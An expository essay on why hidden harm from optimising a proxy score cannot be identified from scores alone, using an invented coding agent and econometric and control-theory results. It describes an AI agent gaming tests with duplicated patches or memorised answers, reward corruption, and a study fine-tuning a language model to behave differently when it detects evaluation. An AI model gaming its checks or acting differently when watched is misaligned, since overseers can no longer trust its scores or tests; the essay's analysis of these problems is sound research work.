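# Underidentification in multidimensional proxy-optimisation models: why hidden harm cannot be recovered from observed scores alone

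## What are a proxy score, a protected target and an identified harm?

A proxy is a quantity that people measure because the thing they care about is harder to measure. Schools use test scores to stand in for learning, funders use publication counts to stand in for good research, and AI developers train and compare systems on numerical scores that stand in for useful work. Once people reward the number, or a training process pushes it up, it can diverge from the thing it stands in for. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, collect cases from monetary policy, education, machine learning, ecology and neuroscience and call the common pattern proxy failure, a term they use for any divergence between proxy and goal, even a partial one.

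A divergence between a score and its target does not show whether anyone ended up worse off. Pupils whose teachers drill them for an exam may learn less than their results suggest, yet still learn more than they would have without the exam. To determine whether they lost out, we need to compare how much they learn with and without the pressure on scores. The scores alone often cannot provide that comparison, however many there are. Econometricians call this an identification problem.

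Goodhart's law is one of two statements of the proxy problem from the 1970s that became known as laws. British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984) described how troublesome it proved in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a chapter that first appeared in 1975. He remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone uses it for control. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* attributes the catchier version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

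*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) notes that the psychologist Donald Campbell reached the idea independently of Goodhart and slightly earlier. Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974 and published it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Under Campbell's law, heavy use of an indicator in decisions invites people to corrupt it and also distorts the social process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors paid according to pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Goodhart's remark concerns only the loss of information, while Campbell's claim about distortion concerns damage and needs a different kind of evidence.

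### The running example

Suppose an AI agent writes programs on request. A suite of automated tests scores each program by running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. The owners of the software want the tests to pass, but they also want maintainable code, which another programmer can read, repair and extend next year. The tests do not measure maintainability. This example and its numbers are invented.

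Write the outcome of a project as a pair (x, h). The first entry, x, is the percentage of tests that the program passes. The second, h, is the hidden dimension: it collects what the owners value and the tests leave out, chiefly maintainability, on a scale from 0 to 100 on which one point is worth as much to the owners as one point of x. The proxy score s and the protected target v are then

s = x,  v = x + h.

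More generally, an outcome has features x₁, …, xₙ, the score is a function of the first k features, and the target is a function of all n. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses much the same set-up, with a metric and a goal that are both functions of one underlying state. Real targets weight features unequally and include interactions between them, but the simple sum is enough for the definitions.

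An optimiser is any process that changes the outcome so as to raise s. It could be training that rewards passed tests, selection of the best-scoring program from a thousand candidates, or the agent's own habit of revising until the tests pass. It games the score when it raises s by means that do not raise v to match. An agent might fix each failing case with a separate, slightly altered copy of the same block of code, so that every fix works but the whole becomes harder to maintain. More crudely, it might recognise a test's input and return a memorised answer. The same sum applies here, since x rises by a point and the owners gain nothing useful, so h must fall by a point. The optimiser need not intend to cheat. John and colleagues likewise treat proxy failure in general as a mechanical consequence of optimising an imperfect proxy.

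### Harm and shortfall

Let v⁰ be the value of the target without optimisation of the score and v¹ its value with it. Harm is the difference

H = v⁰ − v¹,

so that negative harm is benefit. In the running example, with Δ for the change that optimisation brings about, H = −(Δs + Δh). The owners suffer harm only if the hidden dimension falls by more than the score rises.

Shortfall uses another yardstick. If v* is the best value of the target that anyone could have reached with the means available, the shortfall is L = v* − v¹. Suppose that v* is 150, and compare a project without optimisation to two ways in which optimisation might have turned out:

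| | Score s | Hidden dimension h | Target v | Harm H | Shortfall L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 60 | 50 | 110 | – | 40 |
| Optimised, mild neglect | 90 | 40 | 130 | −20 | 20 |
| Optimised, severe neglect | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 50 |

With mild neglect, the agent gamed the score, since s rose by 30 and v by only 20. The owners are still 20 points better off than they would have been with no optimisation, though 20 points short of what they could have had. A reviewer who finds the copied code and reports that optimisation damaged the software has mistaken a shortfall for harm. Shortfall L and harm H are related by L = (v* − v⁰) + H, and v* − v⁰ is never negative because the unoptimised outcome is feasible. Shortfall is therefore at least as large as harm, and it can be large even when harm is zero or negative.

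Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar distinction in a schooling example. If a teacher trains general test-taking skill, two tests that used to correlate will probably correlate less, but the overall outcome is not necessarily worse than it would have been without the training.

Here, "without" refers to what would have happened to the same project had nobody optimised the score, which no one can observe once somebody has optimised it. Studies of medical treatments and social programmes have the same problem. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of what econometricians mean by identification, gives the standard notation, in which Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and the average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). Harm is Y(0) − Y(1), with optimisation as the treatment and the target as the outcome. In a real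 software project, comparing the target before and after optimisation can mislead, because staff, tools and requirements change in the meantime. In the toy models nothing else changes, so the target's value before optimisation can serve as its value without optimisation.

Random assignment usually solves this problem for treatments. A firm could randomly choose which projects get the optimised agent, and the difference in average score between the two groups would estimate the effect on s. The effect on v would remain unknown because nobody measured v in either group.

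### What moves the hidden dimension

Whether h falls, and how far, depends on how the work that raises the score interacts with the work that serves the rest of the target. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the classic treatment, an economic model of pay. A principal (such as an employer) hires an agent (here a person, such as a teacher) who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. The paper's leading case is the dispute over paying teachers by pupils' test scores. Let t₁ be effort on basic skills, which the tests measure with some error, and t₂ effort on higher-order thinking, which they do not measure at all. Effort costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂) and is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the school. Subscripts on B and C denote partial derivatives, so C₁ is the marginal cost of t₁.

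If the school pays α per unit of measured performance, the teacher raises t₁ until C₁ = α. Higher-order thinking earns nothing extra, so the teacher supplies it up to the point where C₂ = 0. That point need not be zero effort, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work unpaid and even enjoy it up to a limit. Now let the school increase α. For C₂ to stay at zero as t₁ grows, t₂ must change at the rate −C₁₂/C₂₂, and the value to the school of one more unit of measured effort is

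B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂.

The first term is the direct gain. The second term, including its minus sign, is the effect through the unmeasured task. Its sign is the opposite of C₁₂'s because B₂ and C₂₂ are both positive. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time and attention, C₁₂ is positive and a reward for test scores draws effort away from the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is negative if one task makes the other easier, in which case the reward improves higher-order teaching as well. The sum of the two terms is also the numerator in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best α. When competition between the tasks is strong enough to make this sum negative, the best reward for the measured task is negative too, even though that task is valuable in itself.

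Their example of a home-remodelling contractor is more extreme. The contractor has a single stock of attention that can go to any part of the job. Timely completion can be measured, but courtesy and care over detail cannot, so any bonus for finishing on time draws all of the contractor's attention away from courtesy and care. If the job is worthless without some care, the efficient contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

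For the coding agent, C₁₂ corresponds to whether tidy code makes the next test easier or harder to pass. Either is plausible, because clear structure helps with later fixes, but a quick patch is often the fastest way to pass a test today. The outcome in the multitask model depends on C₁₂ and B₂, and somebody who sees only test results observes neither.

### Identification

More results would reduce some of that observer's uncertainty. If pass rates vary between projects with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 100 independent projects has a standard error of 2 points, and the average over 10,000 has a standard error of 0.2. More projects would not reduce the observer's uncertainty about maintainability, because each one adds another test result and another unrecorded value of h.

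Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated the two difficulties by splitting inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution that produced them, and a larger sample makes it more accurate. The second goes from that distribution to the behaviour behind it. To study the second step alone, one assumes the distribution is known exactly, as if the data were unlimited, and asks what would still be unknown. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, explains that in practice bigger samples make the inferences researchers already draw more precise but do not allow new kinds of inference, which require new knowledge of the population or data on different features of it.

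The formal definitions go back to *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* by Koopmans and Reiersol (1950). They define a structure as one complete account of how unobserved variables generate the observed ones, and a model as the set of structures that the investigator's assumptions allow. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of observed data. Koopmans and Reiersol wrote, "Anything not implied in this distribution is not a possible object of statistical inference". The table's two optimised rows are observationally equivalent because h drops from 50 to 40 in one account and from 50 to 10 in the other, but both accounts imply scores of 60 and then 90.

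A quantity is point identified, or simply identified, if it has the same value in every structure that the assumptions allow and that is observationally equivalent to the true one. The 30-point rise in the score is identified. Harm is also identified if we assume that the hidden dimension did not change, in which case it is −30, a benefit. Without that assumption, harm is underidentified, meaning that more than one value would fit even unlimited data.

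Koopmans and Reiersol give an example in which an assumption about a distribution can determine whether the data identify a slope. Two quantities lie on a straight line, and the investigator observes both with normally distributed errors (errors that follow the bell curve). If the true quantities are also normally distributed, the data provide only two means, two variances and a covariance, which any slope can reproduce. If the true quantities follow some other distribution, features of the data beyond these five numbers can identify the slope.

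Researchers long treated identification as a yes-or-no question. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) traces scattered exceptions back to bounds that Ragnar Frisch derived in 1934, and dates a coherent body of work to the 1990s, much of it building on his own papers. That work centres on the identified set, which contains every value of a quantity that fits the observed data and the stated assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls this set the "sharp identification region". A quantity is partially identified when the set contains more than one value but not every logically possible value.

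Harm in the running example is partially identified. Both x and h run from 0 to 100, so before anyone looks at the data, harm could be anywhere from −200 to 200. The score is 60 without optimisation and 90 with it. If we assume nothing about h beyond its scale, these scores narrow the possible harm to the interval from −130 to 70, which still includes both positive and negative values.

Stronger assumptions would narrow the interval but make the inference less credible, a tradeoff that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. For example, the assumption that h did not change reduces an interval 200 points wide to a single number, but it presupposes what the owners of the software wanted to find out. Koopmans and Reiersol argued in 1950 that assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly from considerations of simplicity, but never from the wish to make an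 interesting quantity identifiable.

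## Why can the same scores go with benefit or with harm?

In the invented coding project, a rise in the test score from 60 to 90 was consistent with either a benefit of 20 points or a harm of 10. In a model with one recorded feature and one hidden feature, any scores are consistent with any amount of benefit or harm, which can be proved in one line of algebra.

### The two-feature model

Write x₁ for the recorded feature (the test results, until now x) and x₂ for the hidden one (maintainability, until now h). Let one point of x₂ be worth θ points of x₁ to the owners. The score and the target are then

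s = x₁,  v = x₁ + θx₂,

and optimisation changes the target by

Δv = Δs + θΔx₂.

Take θ = 1 and suppose that optimisation raises the score from 10 to 16. The hidden feature starts at 10, which puts the target at 20. What happens to the target depends on how far x₂ falls:

| | Score s | Hidden feature x₂ | Target v | Harm H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 10 | 10 | 20 | – |
| Optimised, x₂ falls to 8 | 16 | 8 | 24 | −4 |
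| Optimised, x₂ falls to 1 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 3 |

Someone who receives only the scores gets 10 and then 16 in either case.

Now choose any number H and ask whether the harm could have been H. Harm is −Δv, so it equals H exactly when

Δx₂ = −(H + Δs)/θ.

If θ is not zero, some change in x₂ satisfies this equation, and that change does not affect the scores because x₂ does not enter them. A harm of 3 requires x₂ to fall by 9, a harm of 100 requires a fall of 106, and a benefit of 100 requires a rise of 94. The identified set for harm is therefore the whole number line. The same argument applies to a thousand projects with a thousand different scores, since we can choose any harm for each project and solve for its Δx₂.

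Two accounts with the same scores but different harms are enough to show that the scores do not identify the harm, and the two optimised rows of the table are such a pair. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, add that a quantity can be identifiable at one observation but not at another.

Limits on the features can sometimes rule out harm. Suppose θ = 1 and both features range from 0 to 100. If the score rises from 60 to 90, harm is still possible. If it rises from 0 to 100, x₂ cannot fall by more than the score has risen, so optimisation does no harm, although the benefit could be anything from 0 to 200. In general, harm remains possible as long as θ times the largest possible fall in x₂ exceeds Δs. Other restrictions, such as a fixed budget of effort that forces x₂ down as s goes up, could also narrow the set of possible effects, but an analyst has to get them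 from somewhere other than the scores.

### How far the hidden feature moved, and how much it matters

The term θΔx₂ contains two unknowns, and learning only one of them is not enough to tell benefit from harm. Suppose a reviewer establishes that x₂ fell by 4 but does not know θ. The target then changed by 6 − 4θ, which is a gain if θ is below 1.5 and a loss if it is above. Or suppose the owners are sure that θ = 2 but nobody has looked at the code. They were harmed if x₂ fell by more than 3, but they do not know whether it did.

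The same optimised program, with the same score and the same tangled code, can benefit one owner and harm another. How far maintainability fell is a fact about the program, and a competent programmer could investigate it by reading the code. How much the fall matters depends on what the owners intend to do with the program. θ is close to zero for a script that a team will run once and delete, where untidy code does almost no harm, but it may be well above 1 for a payroll system that has to last twenty years.

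Maintainability also has no natural unit. If a reviewer switches from a 100-point scale to a 200-point scale, every Δx₂ doubles, θ halves, and the target stays the same. We therefore can't tell whether a 4-point fall in maintainability reflects harm unless we know how much a point on that scale counts toward the target.

### A contaminated score

In the two-feature model the score omits something valuable. A score can also include something worthless. Let q be the real quality of the work and g the points that come from gaming, and write

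s = q + g,  v = q.

For the coding agent, q could count the tests that pass because the program works, and g the tests that pass because it returns memorised answers. Harm is −Δq, or equivalently Δg − Δs. If the score rises by 6, the work could have improved by 6 points with no change in gaming (Δq = 6, Δg = 0). The work could also have got slightly worse while gaming added 7 points (Δq = −1, Δg = 7).

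Setting g = −θx₂ turns the contaminated score into the two-feature model, because then q = s − g = x₁ + θx₂. In the harmful row of the table, g rises from −10 to −1 and q falls from 20 to 17. Someone who has only the scores faces the same identification problem whether an unmeasured feature is neglected or a measured one is faked, even though the two look very different to a reviewer of the code.

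In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study a more general form of contamination. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. Everitt and colleagues give each state of the agent's world a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function converts it into the reward the agent observes. Because the function can differ from state to state, it covers faulty sensors, bugs in a scoring program and tampering. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. Someone who received only the points could not tell that the boat was losing, though this was clear to anyone watching the game.

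The proof of the impossibility theorem replaces every true reward r with 1 − r, and every corruption function with one that first reverses this change, so the observed rewards stay the same. If optimisation originally moved an agent from a state with true reward 0.5 to one with true reward 0.9, a benefit of 0.4, then after the replacement the same move takes the agent from 0.5 to 0.1, a harm of 0.4. So for every account in which optimisation did good, another in which it did equal harm implies the same observations.

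Everitt and colleagues use the twins to prove that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst available policy. Regret is the true reward the best policy would have collected minus the true reward the agent collected. They illustrate this with a household robot whose sensor registers full reward in the shower because the water short-circuits it. From the observed rewards alone, the robot cannot rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

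Everitt and colleagues also remark that the theorem is unsurprising, since allowing every possible corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. Progress depends on restricting the functions. One natural restriction is to keep the observed reward within some small distance of the true reward. For example, if g in the additive model always lies between −2 and 2, it can rise by at most 4, so a gain of 6 in the score implies a gain of at least 2 in quality. But Everitt and colleagues reject this restriction because all their examples violate it. A corrupt state can have a very high observed reward and a true reward of zero. They assume instead that designers can guarantee some states to be free of corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. These assumptions require knowledge about the agent's world that the rewards do not supply.

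### Many dimensions

Let an outcome x have any number of features, and let the score S(x) and the target V(x) be any functions of those features. If two possible outcomes have the same score but different target values, the score does not determine the target. The score identifies the target only if no such pair exists, which means that the target is a function of the score. If only part of the target is a function of the score, the observer learns that part and nothing about the rest.

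When measurements are weighted sums of the features, they determine another weighted sum if and only if its weights are a linear combination of the measurements' weights. Darouach (2026) states this as a standard lemma of linear algebra in *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*. Equivalently, every change in the features that leaves all the measurements unchanged must also leave the weighted sum unchanged.

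Suppose, for example, that a test suite rewards correctness c and speed r equally, so that s = c + r, while the owners' target also includes maintainability m and has different weights: v = 3c + r + m. One can rewrite the target as

v = 2s + (c − r + m).

The score fixes 2s and leaves the bracket free. The bracket contains c and r as well as m, so the danger does not lie only in m. The suite measures both correctness and speed but records only their sum. If the agent gives up a point of correctness for a point of speed, the score stays the same and the target falls by 2.

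A single score over n features leaves n − 1 independent directions in which the outcome can change while the score stays the same. Each additional metric removes at most one of these directions.

### More scores, and a closer look at them

A larger sample cannot help determine whether x₂ fell to 8 or to 1, because any given set of scores has the same probability in either case. An analyst who starts out thinking harm twice as likely as benefit will still think so after seeing ten million scores.

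One might hope that gaming would leave a mark on the shape of the score distribution, even if it left none on the average. Suppose a firm generates a thousand candidate programs and picks one that scores 20 points above average. Suppose also that quality and gaming both vary between programs according to normal distributions, and that the scores have a variance of 100. The variance of the scores is the variance of q plus the variance of g plus twice their covariance (a measure of how far they rise and fall together), and many combinations add up to 100. The expected quality of the chosen program, relative to the average, is 20 times (Var q + Cov)/100:

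| Account | Var q | Var g | Cov(q, g) | Var s | Expected quality of the chosen program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores mostly reflect quality | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 18 above average |
| Scores mostly reflect gaming | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 2 above average |
| Gaming comes at quality's expense | 20 | 180 | −50 | 100 | 6 below average |

Selecting a program by score brings a large benefit, a small benefit or a harm compared with picking one at random, depending on which of the three accounts is true. The thousand scores follow the same bell curve in all three, so no histogram, percentile or test for outliers could distinguish the accounts.

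The outcome also depends on how heavy the tails of the distributions are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same additive model, in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. It finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the discrepancy is normally distributed. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous values are much more common, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal and again finds a range of outcomes as selection on the proxy becomes stricter, from the goal rising to its maximum to the goal falling to its minimum.

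Whether high scores go with benefit or harm depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, and the distribution of scores does not show which part of a score is discrepancy. Suppose the goal has thin tails and the discrepancy is independent of it and has thick tails. The score is the sum of the two, so swapping their distributions leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. An investigator would see the thick tail in the scores but could not tell whether the extreme scores came from exceptional work or from extreme gaming.

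Statisticians call separating a sum into its parts deconvolution, and they usually assume that they know the noise distribution. Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy (2020), in *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals*, show that this assumption is sometimes unnecessary. Each observation must have at least two components. The signal's components must depend on each other, the noise in each component must be independent of the signal and of the other noise, and the signal's tails must be lighter than those of a normal distribution. Gaming could easily break these conditions. For example, an agent that cheats mainly on the problems it cannot solve produces "noise" that depends on the signal, which here is quality.

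Even when all the conditions hold, Gassiat and colleagues recover the two distributions only "up to translation". Adding a constant to every value of the signal and subtracting it from every value of the noise leaves the observations unchanged. The observations therefore can't determine average harm, because the two readings of a 6-point gain, 6 + 0 and −1 + 7, differ by such a constant. Gassiat and colleagues note that assuming the noise averages zero removes the ambiguity. That assumption is often reasonable for a measuring instrument, but for an optimised score it would mean assuming that gaming adds nothing on average, which is the point in dispute.

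### Does a longer record help?

So far the observer has had scores from before and after optimisation, with nothing to connect them to x₂. Hidden features often catch up with a score later, though. Code that is hard to maintain slows down next month's work, and next month's tests may suffer. Suppose that after optimisation has ended, x₂ stays constant and feeds into the score by the rule

s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.5·x₂.

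After a score of 16, the next score is 20 if x₂ is 8 and 16.5 if x₂ is 1. The two accounts match on the first two scores, 10 and 16, but differ on the third, and the observer can recover the hidden feature by doubling the latest increase.

Control theory, which studies how to monitor and steer changing systems, calls a system observable if one can work out its full internal state from its outputs. There is a mechanical test for linear systems, due to Rudolf Kalman. Write down one row for each successive score, containing the coefficients with which the score depends on the starting values of s and x₂:

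| | Coefficient on s | Coefficient on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Score now | 1 | 0 |
| Next score | 1 | 0.5 |

The rank of this matrix is the number of linearly independent rows. Here the rank is 2, which matches the number of unknowns, so the system is observable. If the coefficient 0.5 were 0, both rows would be (1, 0), the rank would be 1, and x₂ could not be recovered from the scores. A third score would add the row (1, 1), which is twice the second row minus the first, so the rank would stay at 2. In any linear system with n state variables, if the first n rows do not have rank n, a longer record of scores will not raise the rank to n.

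An observer often needs only one combination of the variables, not the whole state. Darouach gives the corresponding test, called functional observability, which requires that adding the weights of the desired combination as an extra row does not increase the rank. With the rank already at 2, the target's row (1, θ) passes for any known θ.

Random noise does not change this conclusion, and here a larger sample does help. Suppose luck adds an error with mean zero and standard deviation 5 to each increase in the score. Over 25 periods, the average increase has a standard error of 1 point, which is small enough to distinguish an average of 4 (if x₂ is 8) from an average of 0.5 (if x₂ is 1). The observer now has an ordinary statistical problem instead of an identification problem, but only because they know that the coefficient is 0.5 and that only luck and x₂ move the score.

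Suppose the coefficient is an unknown number b. Every increase in the score then equals b·x₂, so an increase of 4 could mean that b = 0.5 and x₂ = 8, or that b = 4 and x₂ = 1. Villaverde, Tsiantis and Banga (2019), in *Full observability and estimation of unknown inputs, states and parameters*, handle such cases in biological models by treating the unknown coefficient as a state variable that never changes and applying a rank test to the enlarged system. This model now has three unknowns (s, x₂ and b), but the rank is still 2. Deleting the matrix's columns one at a time shows which unknowns cannot be recovered. Deleting the column for x₂ or b leaves the rank at 2, so neither is recoverable, while deleting the column for s lowers the rank to 1, so s is recoverable.

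Borgqvist, Browning and colleagues (2026), in *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries*, reach the same kind of conclusion by looking for transformations of a model's coefficients and states that leave every output unchanged at every moment. They prove that a combination of coefficients and states can be recovered, at least within a small neighbourhood of the true values, exactly when no such transformation changes it. Here, doubling x₂ and halving b leaves every score and the product b·x₂ unchanged, but it changes x₂, so x₂ cannot be recovered from the scores.

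Information beyond the scores can help show whether they go with benefit or harm. As *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* notes, known initial conditions often restore identifiability. If the owners had measured maintainability at 10 before optimisation, when the score was rising by 5 points a period with no one pushing it, they could infer that b is 0.5 and use that value afterwards. But this requires a direct measurement of the hidden feature, and b must stay the same.

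The optimiser's own pushes cause more trouble. In a live project, optimisation seldom stops, so the rule is more like

s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.5·x₂ + u(t),

where u(t) is whatever the optimiser adds to the score in period t. An increase of 4 could come from x₂ = 8 with no push, or from x₂ = 1 with a push of 3.5. If the optimiser can choose u(t) freely, it can reproduce any record of scores for any value of x₂. Unlike luck, the pushes have no reason to average zero, so a longer record does not wash them out.

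Darouach's main theorem covers this situation for systems that change continuously and have unmeasured inputs. It gives a test for whether a quantity of interest could be non-zero while every measurement is zero. In linear systems, this is the same as testing whether two histories could agree on every measurement but differ in that quantity. The test is again a rank condition, now with extra columns for the unknown inputs. The coding model fails it because a steady input of −0.5a exactly hides a feature of size a. Darouach also gives an example in which three variables and the unknown input are all non-zero while both measurements stay at zero.

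In that system the invisible part decays with time. Darouach calls a quantity strongly functionally detectable if its invisible part always decays to zero, so that not knowing it eventually stops mattering. In the coding model x₂ never decays, because bad code generally stays bad until someone fixes it. It would help if the owners switched the optimiser off for a while and watched how the score drifts. They would then know that u(t) is zero, and they could recover x₂ if they also knew the coefficient.

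Even a perfect reconstruction of x₂ leaves θ unknown, because θ is what maintainability is worth to the owners and does not appear in the equation for the score. The coefficient 0.5 describes only how maintainability affects later test results. If the longer record shows that x₂ fell from 10 to 1, the target changed by 6 − 9θ at the time of optimisation, which is a benefit if θ is below two thirds and a harm if it is above. The exception is owners who value maintainability solely because it raises later test scores. They could calculate θ from maintainability's effect on those scores, but their target is a function of the full record, so nothing was hidden from them in the long run.

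### Behavioural tests of AI systems

Santos-Grueiro (2026) makes the same argument about AI systems in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, later retitled *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*. Here the hidden quantity is how a system behaves when nobody is testing it. Santos-Grueiro asks whether a language model's good behaviour under evaluation can establish that it is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms in all situations. An evaluation covers a finite set of interactions, and the model may behave differently when it picks up signals that correlate with being evaluated, such as the wording of a prompt. Santos-Grueiro calls this evaluation awareness and stresses that it need not involve any intent to deceive.

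The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions, that the hypotheses about the model include some on which its behaviour depends on evaluation signals, and that two hypotheses agree on all the tested interactions but differ on some untested ones. No behavioural test within that evaluation can then tell these two hypotheses apart. Each tested interaction has the same probability under both, so multiplying the probabilities gives the same distribution of data.

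The third assumption already contains nearly all of this conclusion. If two hypotheses agree wherever the evaluator looks, the evaluator cannot tell them apart. The proof depends little on evaluation awareness, and would hold equally well for two models that ignore evaluation signals and differ only on some untested question. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this dependence, calling the "expressive richness" of the hypothesis space a critical assumption and the theorem conditional. The two-feature model makes a corresponding assumption, that x₂ can change by any amount without changing the score. The mathematics is sound in both cases, and the remaining question is whether the assumption fits the system being studied.

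Santos-Grueiro's first evidence comes from a simulated grid world with a bridge, where an agent must avoid lava. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge during evaluation but appear only half the time in deployment. One policy avoids lava regardless, while another takes risky shortcuts when guardrails are scarce. Across 100,000 simulated episodes each, the two policies failed in 0.009% and 0.008% of evaluation runs, respectively, but in 0.024% and 48.381% of deployment runs.

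The second piece of evidence comes from an experiment on an actual language model, Llama-3.2-3B. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned it on about 1,500 examples to output a "refuse" label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when the prompt announced deployment. With the original prompts, the model gave the intended label every time on questions it had not seen in training. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the prompts, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and it output "comply" for just one of the 1,440 paraphrased deployment prompts.

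The experiment shows that a current type of model can represent such a switch and that ordinary fine-tuning can install it. Santos-Grueiro takes this as a reply to the objection that training favours simple solutions and would therefore remove conditional behaviour. The reply is only partly convincing, because the training data explicitly rewarded the switch. The experiment does not show how often such a switch arises when no developer is trying to create one, and the switch it produced was brittle.

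Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that restricting the hypothesis space would weaken the result. If policies were too simple to represent context, a model's behaviour could be identifiable in principle, but large language models are plainly not that simple. A more practical restriction concerns the evaluation itself. Santos-Grueiro derives an upper limit on the difference between a model's overall distribution of actions in evaluation and in deployment. The limit is lower when the model's observations carry less information about which setting it is in. If everything the model observes is equally likely in both settings, the limit is zero, and its average behaviour in tests matches its average behaviour in use.

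## Do theorems about proxy failure settle whether harm occurred?

The observed scores are consistent with the hidden feature moving in either direction. Several published theorems add assumptions about how it moves, and some appear to show that optimising an incomplete score must harm the target. If that were right, an observer could infer harm just from knowing that such a score had been optimised. For each theorem, we need to know which outcome is the baseline and which assumption implies a loss relative to it.

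### Finite resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective. The person's target depends on all L attributes of the state of the world, but the robot's score depends on only some of them. The target and the score are continuous and increase with every attribute they depend on. A cost function C also increases with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if C is at most zero. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

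In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges to a state with the highest feasible score, every attribute missing from the score is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts, and raise the score further. They remark that this end state may even be optimal.

The second theorem seems to show that harm occurs. Its condition is that, for every level u of the target, the states that the cost function allows and that are worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. The floors play no part in this condition. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either undesirable or too costly for the cost function to allow. Under this condition, for any level u and any hidden attribute, optimising the score eventually drives the target down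 to u or below if that attribute's floor is low enough. If u is just under the target's starting value, this means the target ends up lower than it started, which is harm. But the floor has to be low enough for the chosen u, and the theorem doesn't establish how low the real floor is.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system that has four attributes, namely advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The target is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the score is the sum of the first two, maximising it brings each of those to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, which gives a target of about 14.1. The best feasible target is 20. Optimisation therefore does harm if the target started above 14.1 and good if it started below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that diversity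 and well-being start high, and in their simulation the target rises, levels off and then falls below its starting value.

### Two starts with the same scores

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines these theorems with a smaller example. There are two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. The target is x + y, the score is x, and the feasible states satisfy

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,  x ≥ 0,  y ≥ 0.

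The highest feasible score is log₂ 19, or about 4.25, and it leaves no room for any y. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a target of 6.64. Neth points out that a project starting at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off. Moving the start to (2, 3) turns the gain into a loss:

| | Start at (2, 2) | Start at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after | 2, then 4.25 | 2, then 4.25 |
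| Target before | 4 | 5 |
| Target after | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Harm | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Shortfall | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The scores can also match at every moment in between. This happens if the optimiser raises x at the same steady pace in both projects and reduces y only when the constraint forces it to. The target rises to 6 in the project that starts at (2, 2) and to about 6.6 in the one that starts at (2, 3), then falls to 4.25 in both.

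Suppose an observer of this example knows the feasible set, the formula for the target, and that optimisation ran to completion, as well as the scores. They can work out that y ended at zero and the target at 4.25, but not where y began. With x at 2, y could have begun anywhere from 0 to 4, so harm could be anything from −2.25 to 1.75. The first theorem determines the target's value with optimisation, but harm also depends on what that value would have been without optimisation.

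### What Compactness leaves out

Neth calls the condition in the second theorem Compactness and has two objections to it, one of which is that it is too weak. Compactness holds in the example for every starting point, yet the project that began at (2, 2) gained, because y could not fall below zero. If the floor for y were −1, that project would end near (4.29, −1) with a target of 3.29, a harm of 0.71. So whether this project gains or is harmed depends on the value of the floor, which Compactness does not specify.

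Neth also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every target that is bounded below. If no state can be worth less than some level, then for any u below that level, requiring a state to be worth at least u leaves the whole set of feasible states, which is unbounded. For example, replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) keeps the ranking of states but puts all values between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, even though the same states are still worse than the starting state. Whether a condition for distinguishing harm from benefit holds should not depend on such a change of scale, since the sign of harm depends only on which of two states is better.

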